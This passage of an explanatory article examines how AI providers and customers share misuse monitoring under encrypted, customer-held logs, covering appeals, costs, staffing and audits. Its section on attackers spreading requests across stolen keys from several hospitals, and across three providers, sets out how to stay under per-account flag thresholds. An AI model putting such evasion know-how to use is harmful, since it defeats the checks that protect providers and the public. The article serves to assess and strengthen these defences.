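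It is harder to say what happens to a customer that ignores its alerts. The most specific published rule is AWS's general policy for Bedrock. If AWS's systems find a possible violation, it may email the customer about it, and it may suspend access to a model or the whole service if nobody answers. The email goes to the address on the AWS account, which at many hospitals probably belongs to the person who opened it years ago.

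### Appealing when the provider cannot see the text

If OpenAI's software flags a poison control centre's requests as planning for a poisoning, OpenAI sees only a label such as "biological or chemical threat, high severity". Its staff can't check whether the requests came from nurses answering calls from worried parents. According to OpenAI, the customer investigates using the information in its own systems and can choose to share some of it to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

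The centre therefore must have the evidence. Convective describes records that OpenAI cannot decrypt with its key alone, but not whether the customer can read them with its own key alone. If it can't, the centre will need its own log of prompts. The centre should test this before the first alert, because OpenAI's cybersecurity restrictions can cut off the tool for a week, which would be a serious problem for a service that answers emergency calls.

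Sharing the evidence also gives up some of the privacy the system was meant to protect. The centre could remove the callers' names and still explain itself, but a criminal defence lawyer would find this much harder. If her questions about a client's malware trigger an alert, the best proof of her innocence may be what the client told her, which she generally cannot reveal without his consent. OpenAI could help by accepting other evidence, such as confirmation of her profession and the kind of case.

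Under the arrangement Anthropic announced, the customer's staff decide how to handle a flag, so most appeals are unnecessary. An analyst at the poison control centre reads the conversation, sees that it is routine and closes the case. An appeal matters only if Anthropic restricts the account for some other reason, such as the results of its single-request classifiers. In that case, the customer would again have to explain conversations that Anthropic cannot see.

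Both designs make it harder for the provider to learn from its mistakes. In June, Anthropic gave reducing false positives as one reason for keeping the data. Under EFS, its staff cannot read the conversations that its software wrongly flagged, and it does not train classifiers on them. If hospitals clear the same false alarm 500 times, Anthropic may never learn that its software wrongly flags toxicology notes. With little loss of privacy, customers could report the reason for each false alarm, such as "routine toxicology", without sharing the text.

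### Attackers who spread across customers

Customer-held logs make it harder to detect coordination between accounts, which both companies want to find, because every customer has a separate log.

In the earlier example, a steady attacker collected 20 flags in a month and an ordinary account collected 4. If the attacker splits the same requests evenly between stolen keys from five hospitals, each key gets only 4 of his flags. A rule to investigate accounts with 10 flags in 30 days would almost certainly miss him at every hospital.

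Software that reads all five logs could connect the requests, for example by noticing the same unusual code. Neither company has explained in its announcement whether its system compares one customer's text with another's. Many customers would object if it did, since the software would have to use something learned from one hospital's log to analyze another's. Even with such comparisons, Anthropic's software would not see traffic on Bedrock or Google's service, where the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps the data, so an attacker who used all three routes would face three separate monitors.

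Providers can still make some comparisons across customers without the logs. OpenAI can count alerts across all its customers, so it could notice that five hospitals had a high-severity cybersecurity alert on the same night. Providers also see connection details, which can link accounts without the text of the conversations, but attackers who share no infrastructure would be harder to find.

### Who pays for the storage and the staff

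Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing the log, reading and writing it, and moving data out of the cloud. A hospital's text notes take up little space. Coding agents produce much more data, because they may send large parts of a program with every request.

Suppose a software company has 1,000 engineers who each make 500 agent requests a day, and each request contains 0.4 megabytes of text. A 30-day log would hold 6,000 gigabytes. If the company's cloud provider charges 2 cents a month to store a gigabyte and 9 cents to move one out, storing the log would cost $120 a month, and moving each conversation out once for monitoring would cost $540. If the monitor ran outside that cloud and reread the full log every day, the transfers would cost about $16,200 a month. Customers should therefore ask where the monitoring software runs and how often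 it reads the log.

Staff will usually cost more than storage. As Pogorelec put it in September, the alert queue now belongs to the customer. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary users a month, as in the earlier example. A hospital with 3,000 doctors would get about 30 false alerts a month. If each takes an hour, one analyst could handle them in less than a week. A bank with 100,000 employees would get 1,000 a month, enough work for six or seven full-time analysts.

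When customers review their own flags, their staff's working hours matter as well as the volume of flags. Thieves who can take over a company's systems within hours may start at two in the morning on a Sunday. Keeping one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people. Large banks already have security teams on duty around the clock, which may help explain why they were content to review the flags themselves. A small clinic doesn't, so its flags would probably wait until Monday. It may be safer with a provider that can block an account automatically.

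Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made the same point about PSP in August. He told CBINEWS that zero data retention had moved the work of investigating to the customer without removing it. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic announced EFS about a week later and now leaves both the case and the alert with the customer, which gives the customer even more of the work than OpenAI does.

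### What outsiders have checked

Gogia thinks such systems are feasible because security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation, but he sees verification as the difficult part. Neither company's announcement mentions an outside audit, a test by hired attackers or a detection rate. Anthropic calls EFS "state-of-the-art" at detecting misuse but gives no supporting figure.

Anthropic's announcement contains many endorsements, including one from the group whose members run security at the largest US banks. These are good evidence that the design fits the customers' rules on who may hold and see data, but they are weak evidence that it detects attacks, because they date from September, before the public beta, and several describe what EFS "will" do. Many of the companies had also helped design the system.

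Customers can check some of the promises. A bank can read its Safety Cases to confirm that they contain no prompts, look in its access records to see how often the monitoring software opens the log, and revoke the software's permission to see whether access stops. The bank cannot see what the software does with the text after decrypting it. A trusted execution environment with attestation would let the bank confirm which program is running, but neither announcement promises one. Tetali, of OpenAI, argues that such technology can give auditable guarantees that are stronger than policy alone.

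The quickest way to test detection is a mock attack. The bank could hire testers to split a harmless imitation of a cyberattack into 40 ordinary-looking requests over two weeks, then count how many pass before an alert arrives. It should clear the test with the provider beforehand so that the provider does not close the account. A single test would prove little, but ten banks could pool their results and publish the first independent detection rate for either system.
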